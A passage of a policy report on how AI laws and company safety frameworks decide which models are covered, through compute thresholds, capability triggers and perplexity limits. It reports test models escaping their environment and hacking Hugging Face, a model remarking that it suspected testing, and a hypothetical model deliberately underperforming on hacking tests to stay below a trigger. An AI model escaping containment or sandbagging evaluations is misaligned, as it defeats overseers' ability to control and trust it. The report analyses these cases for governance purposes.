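That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 but well under half the American one.

The other common method estimates compute from the hardware used. Suppose a company runs 16,000 chips for 70 days, and each can perform 10^15 operations per second but averages 40 percent of that. The total is about 3.9 × 10^25 operations, close to Llama's. A regulator with access to the company's records could use one method to check the other.

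The formula overstates the compute of "mixture-of-experts" models if all their parameters are counted, because these models use only some of them for each token. For a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, entering the full trillion gives a figure 20 times too high.

Developers choose the number of parameters and tokens, so they can usually do this arithmetic before training starts. Outsiders can do it only if the developer publishes those numbers. Curl (2025) points out in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* that Alibaba did not disclose the compute used for its open Qwen models. But Scher notes in an analysis of AI efficiency that the Qwen team often publishes detailed technical reports, so others can estimate the compute.

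Estimates for closed models are much less reliable. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Claude Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's disclosure in December, Nesov concluded in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that several of them were probably below 10^26. An error that large can put a model on the wrong side of the American threshold.

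California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions each year. According to the department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, it must consider whether developers can determine their status before training, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Training compute is a simple test that developers can apply before training, but outsiders can't easily verify the result.

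### What a counting rule must settle

California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", and New York copied this approach. The list of training stages is fairly complete, but it leaves open several questions about how to count compute.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and the developer's software rewards the better attempts. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter per token, and learning from it takes about six. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters writes 20 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from a tenth of them. The writing takes 4 × 10^24 operations and the learning takes 1.2 × 10^24. A developer who counted only the learning would leave out more than three-quarters of the total. The statutes don't separate the two steps, and the more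 natural reading is that both count.

Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. They scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A legal count that stopped after pretraining would omit the operations behind gains like these and give developers a reason to shift compute to reinforcement learning.

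A similar question is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text written by another model. If a model with 400 billion parameters writes five trillion tokens, that takes about 4 × 10^24 operations. Suppose the developer then trains a smaller model on this text with another 8 × 10^24. The European count includes generating synthetic data, so the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the smaller model is presumed to pose systemic risk. If only the training were counted, the model would fall below the threshold.

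It is unsettled whether a company that fine-tunes another developer's model must add that developer's operations to its own. Curl thinks the California text points towards adding them. In Curl's example, Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively, might technically become a frontier developer if it fine-tuned a large enough Qwen model for customer service. But if the original operations are left out, companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, could deploy a model close to the frontier with little oversight.

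The Airbnb example is a little strained, since the company could argue that only the computing power it used itself counts. Curl suggests counting all the operations but covering only companies with a substantial AI development business. That would probably exclude Airbnb, but someone, presumably the company at first, would have to decide what "substantial" means.

#### Distillation

Distillation is the most serious gap in how compute is counted. A smaller "student" model trained to imitate a "teacher" can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less compute of its own. If the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations and the student 4 × 10^25, the student is not a frontier model under the American laws unless the teacher's compute counts too. The company would still be a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but it would not have to meet the duties for releasing a new frontier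 model when it released the student.

Curl suggests that California may need to add the teacher's compute to the student's. Adding all of it would go too far, because a hobbyist who trained a tiny chatbot on a few thousand answers from a frontier model would then have made a frontier model too. A narrower rule could count only the operations the teacher used to write the student's training data. For a teacher with 400 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of answers, that is 8 × 10^23 operations, too few to change the student's status. New York's original RAISE Act avoided this problem by naming distilled models separately, but the 2026 amendment removed that clause.

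#### Merged models and answering time

Developers can also merge models, for example by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no compute. Suppose a laboratory trains a base model with 7 × 10^25 operations, fine-tunes two copies with 2 × 10^25 each, and merges the copies. Counting each operation once gives 1.1 × 10^26. Adding the two copies' totals gives 1.8 × 10^26, because the base model is counted twice. Counting only one copy and its base model gives 9 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold. The California text refers to "a preceding foundation model" in the singular, so it is not obvious how it applies to a merged model with two preceding models.

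Training counts exclude the compute a model uses to answer questions, known as inference compute. Users who pay for more of it can often get better results from the same trained model, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. Adding inference compute to the legal total would not help, because a model could then cross the threshold through heavy use without becoming more dangerous. A model with 100 billion parameters uses 2 × 10^14 operations for an answer of 1,000 tokens, so it would reach 10^26 after 500 billion answers.

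### How fast efficiency gains outdate a number

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so each year developers need about a sixth as much compute as the year before to reach the same capability. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, such estimates combine a common scale of model capabilities with data on training compute, then separate the improvement due to extra compute from the improvement due to better software.

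If the compute needed for a capability falls sixfold each year, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 in about 1.29 years (log 10 ÷ log 6). A model as capable as one at the American threshold today could therefore fall below the European threshold in a little over 15 months.

The pace of efficiency gains is uncertain. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, uses an older figure that efficiency doubles every 16 months. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests the gain might be sixtyfold a year.

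| Efficiency gain | Compute for the same capability after two years | Time until it needs only 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 16 months | 3.5 × 10^25 | 4 years and 5 months |
| Sixfold a year | 2.8 × 10^24 | 15 months |
| Sixtyfold a year | 2.8 × 10^22 | 7 months |

A commenter on the sixtyfold estimate objected that it depends heavily on Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach some level of ability was wasteful, later models will match it with much less compute even if the best methods have improved only slightly. This is a good reason not to use sixtyfold as a measure of scientific progress. The objection is less reassuring for lawmakers, because a threshold based on wasteful models will go out of date just as fast.

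Llama 3.1 also shows how much efficiency varies between developers at the same time. Scher notes that Qwen2.5-72B slightly outperformed it soon after Llama 3.1 was released, with much less training compute. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5-72B on about 18 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 72 billion × 18 trillion, or 7.8 × 10^24 operations. This puts Qwen2.5-72B below the European threshold and Llama 3.1 above it, even though Qwen2.5-72B performs slightly better.

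Efficiency may have improved faster in 2026. OpenAI has published how well 13 of its models since GPT-3.5 predict a fixed set of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that prediction error, measured as log-perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. All three work at METR, which evaluates AI models.

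Larger training runs also reduce this error, so we cannot tell from the trend alone how much of the reduction came from better methods. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. But Radar Digital notes that the measured capabilities of finished models did not accelerate as much.

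California cannot change its compute threshold quickly. An earlier version of SB 53 let the attorney general change the definition of a covered developer by regulation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the technology department, so any change needs a new law. The department's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, but it stopped accepting public comments on June 1, 2026, six months before the most relevant evidence appeared.

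### Most Claude models fell below 10^26

That evidence came from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, on December 4, 2026. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to set shared limits on AI development, and Kaplan responded with some of Anthropic's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

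According to backslashN, the company added that many of the models used "considerably less", and an Anthropic employee confirmed on Twitter that the figures include reinforcement learning. The low numbers therefore don't come from leaving out the later stages of training.

The consequences depend on how far below the line a model was. Three invented models show the range:

| Training compute | California and New York | European Union |
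|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | Frontier model | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 6 × 10^25 | Not a frontier model | Presumed to pose systemic risk |
| 8 × 10^24 | Not a frontier model | No presumption, but the Commission can designate it |

Most of the year's Claude models therefore belong in one of the bottom two rows. All three invented models are far above 10^23, the European guideline for general-purpose models, so the modest European duties would apply to each.

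Under California law, Anthropic is a frontier developer if it has trained, or started to train, at least one model above the 10^26 threshold. Kaplan's word "most" suggests that it has, and Nesov guesses that its largest models, Mythos and Fable, are above the threshold. But California's duty to publish information before releasing a new frontier model would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold, however capable it was, though Anthropic could still publish the same information voluntarily.

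A company with no model above the compute threshold could earn billions of dollars and release some of the world's most capable models without being a frontier developer, because the revenue test applies only to companies that pass the compute test.

Nesov partly defends the threshold. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and techniques discovered since then make training about three times as efficient, a competitor would still need roughly 10^26 to match it. If the most dangerous abilities appear only in the largest models, the American threshold is still about right for them. These figures are guesses, though, and if efficiency improved sixfold a year, the defence would no longer hold within months.

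Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which includes many experiments besides the final training run.

Other gaps in California's law do not concern the compute count. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, as Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. That threshold concerns the kind of incident, and there is no sign that the models' training compute affected the state's conclusion. OpenAI later asked the state to cover frontier models during training and evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.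 Lowering the compute threshold would not make either change.

### Is anyone staying below the line on purpose?

The best-known evidence of companies avoiding a numerical threshold comes from France, where many labour laws start to apply at 50 employees. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found unusually many firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at 50, a pattern economists call bunching. The law is the obvious explanation, since nothing else about running a business makes 49 employees better than 51. They estimated that the rules cost affected firms about as much as a 2.3 percent tax on labour.

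If AI developers behaved the same way, many training runs would end between about 8 × 10^25 and 10^26, with very few just above. Public data are too poor to test this. If estimates can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a run of 9.5 × 10^25 could be estimated at anywhere from 4.8 × 10^25 to 1.9 × 10^26, and errors that large would hide a real cluster. There are also few models of this size, while the French researchers had records for all firms.

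Developers' own reports would be more precise, but they could understate the compute used. Comparisons of French data sources have found weaker bunching in payroll records than in tax returns, which suggests that some firms underreported their employees rather than staying small. A developer with some freedom over how to count synthetic data or merged models could likewise end up just below a threshold without changing its training.

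Companies have an incentive to keep training runs just below the threshold, but it is probably small for most of them. Cutting a planned run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9.9 × 10^25 removes about a sixth of its compute. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, better methods would make up for that in about six weeks. But the duties are fairly light, and a company that already has a frontier model would avoid only the duties attached to the new one. The incentive is strongest for a company with over $500 million in revenue that is about to cross the threshold for the first time, because one training run would bring it all the duties of a large frontier developer.

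Anthropic's figures look much more like ordinary technical change than an attempt to avoid the law. A company trying to avoid it has no reason to go far below the threshold, yet many of Anthropic's models used considerably less than 10^26 operations. Efficient training also saves money with or without a law.

Anthropic is not short of computing power either. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that will have gone to serving customers and running experiments, so a company's total spending is a poor guide to the size of any one training run.

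Distillation is harder to interpret, since developers have a good commercial reason to make small models that are cheap to run. To prove avoidance, an investigator would need evidence such as internal messages about the threshold, or a model that a company split or shrank in a way that made no technical sense. The motive may not matter much to the public, because a capable model below the threshold is exempt from the same duties whether its developer was trying to avoid them or simply had better engineers.

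### A poor measure of risk or a useful first filter?

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the fullest criticism of these laws in July 2024, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. Better data, distillation and extra computing when a model is used can all improve it without a matching increase in training compute, and smaller models have often outperformed larger ones. Hooker concluded that governments' use of fixed thresholds was shortsighted and likely to fail, and recommended that governments that wanted to keep thresholds adjust them as the technology changes and combine them with other measures of risk.

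Two months earlier, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler had defended a more limited use of compute in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk and should not alone determine which safety measures a developer must take. They recommended it as an initial filter to identify models that should face notification requirements and closer examination. Compute suits this purpose because it correlates with capability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. How strict the rules should be would depend on later tests of what the model can do.

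The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, since both reject compute as a complete measure of danger. They differ on how often the filter will miss something important. Letting many harmless models through the filter creates little burden if the next step is only a notification. But if the filter misses a dangerous model, that model may never undergo the later tests. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds* is strongest on this point, and Kaplan's figures support it because they include capable models that the American filter would have missed.

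The defence fits the European law better than the American ones. In Europe, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless, and the Commission can designate a model below it, so officials can correct mistakes in both directions. In California and New York, the threshold sets the limit of the law, and no official has a similar power to bring in a particular model below it. This is partly excusable because the American duties are mainly to publish and report, which is close to what Heim and Koessler thought a filter could justify.

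There is also a practical argument for keeping some number. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments from a legal research institute, argues that thresholds help to keep rules proportionate and narrow, though it acknowledges that specific values are particularly likely to become obsolete. Without any number, a start-up would have to work out whether its model was "frontier" or "high-risk", and the disputes over "substantially assist" in New York City show that the meaning of such terms can be contested.

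### Forecasts of too many covered models

A fixed threshold can also eventually cover more models than lawmakers expected, because chips get cheaper and developers spend more. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls this "scope creep" and notes the yearly review is partly meant to address it.

Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning put numbers on the problem in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They forecast how many models will have passed each threshold by the end of 2028, with ranges that they thought had a 90 percent chance of being right:

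| Threshold | Models above it by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 operations | 45 to 148 |

They also expected the number of newly covered models to grow each year. If the threshold instead covered only models trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year.

Kaplan's disclosure is a reason to suspect that these forecasts are too high, because they extrapolate from public estimates of compute. Fewer companies than models will be affected, because each large developer releases several models. A small developer that crosses the American compute threshold faces only the basic duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

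Whether the additional models would make the law overbroad depends on the law's purpose. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, a model efficiently trained with 10^26 operations in late 2028 would match one that needed 3.6 × 10^27 in late 2026. It would be far more capable than the models the law was written for. If lawmakers are worried about an absolute danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, the law should cover this model even if fifty others are just as capable. The exception is a model that uses a lot of compute but achieves little. The Reason Foundation is right that a fixed threshold would still cover it.

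California's law, however, directs the yearly review to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier". By that standard, a model two years behind the leaders should no longer be covered, whatever it can do. This makes sense for dangers that shrink as defenders catch up. An older model's hacking skills, for example, are less of a threat once companies have used the newest models to fix their software. It makes much less sense for biological weapons, because a newer model doesn't make an older one's instructions any less dangerous.

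These two purposes require opposite changes to the threshold. To keep covering the same level of capability at a sixfold yearly gain, California would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 2.8 × 10^24 within two years. To keep pace with the largest training runs, if those grew fourfold a year, the state would have to raise it to 1.6 × 10^27 over the same period, nearly 600 times the lower figure.

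## Do capability triggers solve the scope problem or move it?

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do, however much compute went into it, so it avoids the choice between lowering and raising a compute threshold. But someone has to establish what the model can do, and so far that has nearly always been the company that built it. The difficulty moves from counting operations to choosing tests and interpreting the results.

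Most working capability triggers are in safety frameworks that companies write for themselves. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research institute GovAI. These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to publish one and follow it, so a company's own trigger can have legal force.

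### From a named danger to a safeguard

A trigger takes five steps to build and apply:

1. The company names a danger, such as an attack with a biological weapon.
2. It chooses tests of whether a model could help somebody cause that harm.
3. It sets the level of ability at which the risk would be unacceptable without more protection.
4. It tests a model and decides whether the results reach that level.
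5. If they do, it applies safeguards, such as filters on dangerous answers or tighter security for the model's weights.

A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one such test for biological weapons. Novices try to complete a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without, and the testers measure how much the model raises their success rate.

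Suppose a company decides in advance that a rise of 20 percentage points in novices' success rate would be unacceptable. It recruits 80 novices and gives half of them the model. Four of the 40 without the model succeed (10 percent), compared with ten of the 40 with it (25 percent). The measured increase of 15 points is below the limit, but with groups this small, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −1 to +31 points. The company has therefore shown neither that the model helps novices nor that its effect is below the limit.

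Whether a company adds safeguards to this model depends on the burden of proof. It would add them if its policy requires proof of safety before leaving them out, but not if its policy requires proof of danger before adding them. A framework can look precise without stating which proof it requires, because the 20-point limit is the same either way.

### How companies have reworded their triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels. The company does not release a model that reaches the High level until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed.

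OpenAI loosened this framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would not release a model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high risk" one with appropriate protections. That change was smaller than it sounds, because the earlier version had measured risk after safeguards. OpenAI made a bigger concession by saying it would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. A competitor's release could therefore weaken OpenAI's duties for a model even if that model's abilities had not changed.

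OpenAI also stopped using the framework to assess whether models could manipulate people, and said it would handle that risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that the company added "research" categories, such as whether a model can conceal its capabilities or evade safeguards. There was good reason to study these abilities because they could make the other tests unreliable, but OpenAI did not give them High and Critical levels of their own.

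Some of the remaining wording resembles the disputed terms "assist" and "replace" in hiring law. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted on the forum GreaterWrong, calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and objects that it requires "automating" attacks. An AI could greatly help human hackers long before it replaced them. The critique also considers such misuse relatively low-stakes while a company runs the model on its own servers, because the company can withdraw the model after noticing small attacks.

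Anthropic's changes went further. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company keep its ordinary safeguards, called ASL-2, only if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. A model that passed a threshold needed the stricter ASL-3 safeguards and a follow-up assessment to confirm they were enough. Anthropic (2026) said it rewrote the policy in February 2026 to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026), version 3.4, opens with recommendations for the whole industry, followed by a safety roadmap and rules for publishing risk reports, some with external review. Notes on the ASL levels are in an appendix.

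Anthropic's rewrite replaced much of the fixed link between capabilities and safeguards with plans, recommendations and reports. GovAI argues that honesty about a company's constraints is better, on balance, than commitments the company won't keep in practice, but thinks the update's overall effect depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react. That view is reasonable for a voluntary promise, but it has a drawback for a scope clause, because outsiders can check a company's actions more easily against a specific promise than against a roadmap.

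Google's framework depends on "critical capability levels", and Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened their definitions to identify the threats that warrant the strictest governance. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains. A review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels and the accompanying stronger security standard, but finds the governance section thin and concludes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

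### When a company cannot rule out a danger

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards, which were aimed mainly at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For every earlier model, the company had been able to rule out that the model had passed the relevant threshold. It could not do this for Opus 4, so it applied the stricter safeguards without having established that the model had passed the threshold. In the invented trial above, this corresponds to acting on the top of the confidence interval instead of the middle.

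The decision had a drawback, since filters strict enough to stop weapons questions will also block some legitimate biology. But a company can relax filters after more testing, while it cannot take back dangerous help it has already given. The policy's wording also favoured caution, because a model of uncertain status was hardly "sufficiently far away" from the threshold.

OpenAI made a similar decision on August 7, 2026, about Astra, a model it was still developing. Under its framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for Astra. OpenAI paused internal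 work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training.

After more testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on September 1 that Astra was the first of the company's models to meet the threshold. Two days later the company released it as GPT-6 Astra, with what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. The trigger changed how OpenAI handled the model for nearly four weeks before release, when no customer could have complained, though it did not prevent the model's release.

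These safeguards take up compute and delay training, which gives a company a reason to prefer a lower classification. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring system used about 20 percent as much compute as the activity it monitored. The company had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned run was still on hold. It attributed the slowdown to Astra and to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

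That break-in shows the risk of relying on a single level. Astra was not involved, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical, so the models responsible were below the level that requires safeguards during development. The classification may still have been right, because one successful attack does not prove that a model can break into "many" well-protected systems. But OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, leaving some training and testing with tools unmonitored. It now requires monitoring of such work for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model it had rated High. By comparing models with Sol, the company avoids having to define a danger in words, but somebody still has to judge which models are as capable.

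Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 18 OpenAI was rewriting the framework itself. It was also unclear to outsiders who was applying it. The Financial Times had reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026).

### Three disputed models

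On April 14, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers without a system card, the document that reports a company's safety tests of a model. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and so would not get a separate card. The company later added that GPT-4.1 was not more intelligent than its o3 model and did not introduce new ways to interact with a model.

This reasoning has some merit, because a weaker model probably adds little danger if the company has already tested and released a stronger one. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, and a model's rank within one company's range is weak evidence of whether it can help somebody do harm. OpenAI had published no test for "frontier" that an outsider could apply to GPT-4.1. No law then required a system card, so the dispute was about the company's own practice.

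Google's dispute concerned the stage of release. It launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 as an "experimental" model and published no model card, its equivalent of a system card. Within days it offered the model free to users of its Gemini app. Google said it had tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It released a short card in mid-April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments, pledges on safety and transparency that AI developers had made in 2024. Google replied that it was fulfilling them.

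A developer can reasonably delay its final report during a trial period, because the model may still change. But the developer should publish something once anyone with an account can use the model, because misuse depends on access, whatever the release is called.

The most important case came after SB 53 took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the release breached SB 53. It argued that OpenAI's framework required models at that level to have safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released this one without them.

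OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require those safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without supervision. The proxy tests it used suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. The company said it was confident it had complied with the law.

A company can reasonably correct a badly worded rule, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to do serious damage by itself. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI could have amended the framework before it had a model to which the condition mattered. Instead it explained its intention at release, so the company that wrote the rule and was bound by it also decided what it meant. An employer that decides its résumé score does not "substantially assist" a recruiter is also interpreting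 a rule that binds it, but the city wrote that rule.

In May OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the European code of practice. According to OpenAI (2026), the older framework remains the foundation but includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. Separating the two could make the company's legal duties clearer, but it could also help OpenAI argue that California cannot enforce a promise found only in the older document.

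### Tests that understate a model

A model's test result depends on how much effort testers put into elicitation, which means giving the model good instructions, software tools and a program that lets it work in steps. Weak elicitation makes a capable model look less capable. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted how AI agents would perform at the start of 2026 on SWE-Bench, a test of repairing real software. The predicted success rate was 54 percent with little elicitation and 87 percent with the best available methods. If a trigger were set at 70 percent, the effort put into elicitation would determine whether the model was covered.

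These were forecasts for a coding test, so the gap for weapons or hacking may be larger or smaller. But a company that prefers not to trigger its own safeguards has little incentive to look for the best method, and outsiders may find it only after release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared 12 companies' policies and found that only seven had provisions on elicitation, while nine covered how often to test.

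A model can also recognise a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. Good behaviour in such a test is weaker evidence of how the model will act in ordinary use, although these remarks do not prove that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion.

Suspicion matters most for tests of what a model is inclined to do. A model that performs below its ability is a more direct threat to a capability trigger. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a set of hacking problems, but its training has made it reluctant to help with attacks. It might try less hard without disclosing this, and solve only 40 percent.

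If the trigger were set at 50 percent, that reluctance would keep the model's score below it, and the company, seeing only the low score, could not tell reluctance from inability. A hiring tool cannot similarly influence whether Local Law 144 covers it, and no model can change the number of operations used to train it.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed tracking AI progress by how well models predict text, a measure that needs no judgement about particular dangers. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what AI systems can do comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text, so better prediction should track progress. Laboratories could adopt common limits based on this and other measurements, and agree not to pass each limit until they were better able to understand and monitor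 their models.

Perplexity measures how surprised a model is by text it has not seen. If it gave the pieces of text that actually came next probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then:

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For two pieces of text with probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better for both.

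The measure is attractive partly because it is a single number. Kaplan acknowledges that developers can already use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A model is also probably less able to underperform on this measure deliberately, because the developer takes it before training the model to act as an assistant.

Kaplan's reply for Anthropic in December used OpenAI's own loss figures to show what the measure misses. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the numbers, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal version of an index by Epoch AI:

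| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which loss does not measure. Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning and so increase the risk of misalignment. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

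The objection most relevant to scope is that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan argues that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Companies normally want high scores on AI tests, but a limit would give them a reason to score poorly on purpose, which is much easier.

A company might avoid a trigger based on loss by changing only how its model divides text. Mowshowitz points out that different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into pieces, give different scores. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-character passage equally well, with a total loss of 250. One cuts it into 250 pieces, for a loss of 1.0 per piece, and the other into 200, for a loss of 1.25. A rule covering models with a loss below 1.1 per piece would cover only the first. Measuring loss per character would fix this problem,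 but laboratories also use different test texts. Faisal notes that for this reason nobody can compare the heights of the OpenAI and Anthropic curves, only their shapes.

Even an honest limit would not stop much of AI progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open models with the same perplexity still gained capability about half as fast as the best open models overall, with a 95 percent interval of 35 to 75 percent. If that held for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, the limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

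Pachocki had proposed using loss alongside other measurements, so Kaplan's examples count more against a limit based on loss alone than against the full proposal. Kaplan proposes adding a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together these would be harder to game than loss. But the capability score and the monitoring tests bring back the problems of weak elicitation and underperformance, which perplexity largely avoided, so Kaplan wants outside auditors inside the laboratories to check the numbers.

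### How far this resembles employers judging their own tools

A frontier developer applying its own trigger is in much the same position as an employer applying New York City's hiring law. Each decides whether it is covered, bears the consequences, and holds most of the evidence. Terms such as "sufficiently minimize" leave about as much room for argument as the hiring law's "substantially assist".

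The developer has more freedom than employers had in one respect, because it can rewrite the trigger. All 12 policies in METR's comparison include a procedure for updating them. Employers had to persuade DCWP to change its definition and often failed.

But outsiders can see far more of what frontier developers do than of what employers do. The Midas Project could compare a published framework with OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex and identify a specific clause that it thought the company had broken. Nobody could do this with the hundreds of employers that posted no audit, because outsiders couldn't tell whether the law applied to them. There are also few frontier developers, and their releases attract attention within hours. This advantage is much smaller for models that a company uses only internally, as in the Hugging Face incident.

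Outside testing could reduce reliance on a company's word. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI began a pilot in November with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors evaluate the models' alignment and safeguards, as well as the company's monitoring. They could find that OpenAI had rated a model too low, but those tasks do not give them the power to move it from High to Critical.

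## Which drafting remedies have been tried?

The remedies with the most evidence behind them come from outside AI law. The European Union uses published user numbers to decide which online platforms face its strictest rules, and American banks have decades of experience with rules against splitting cash deposits. Europe's AI Act gives officials some promising powers, but there is little evidence yet of how well they work. New York City has not tried making employers explain why they think its hiring law does not cover them, though that remedy might help the law most.

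| Remedy | Failure it mainly addresses | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
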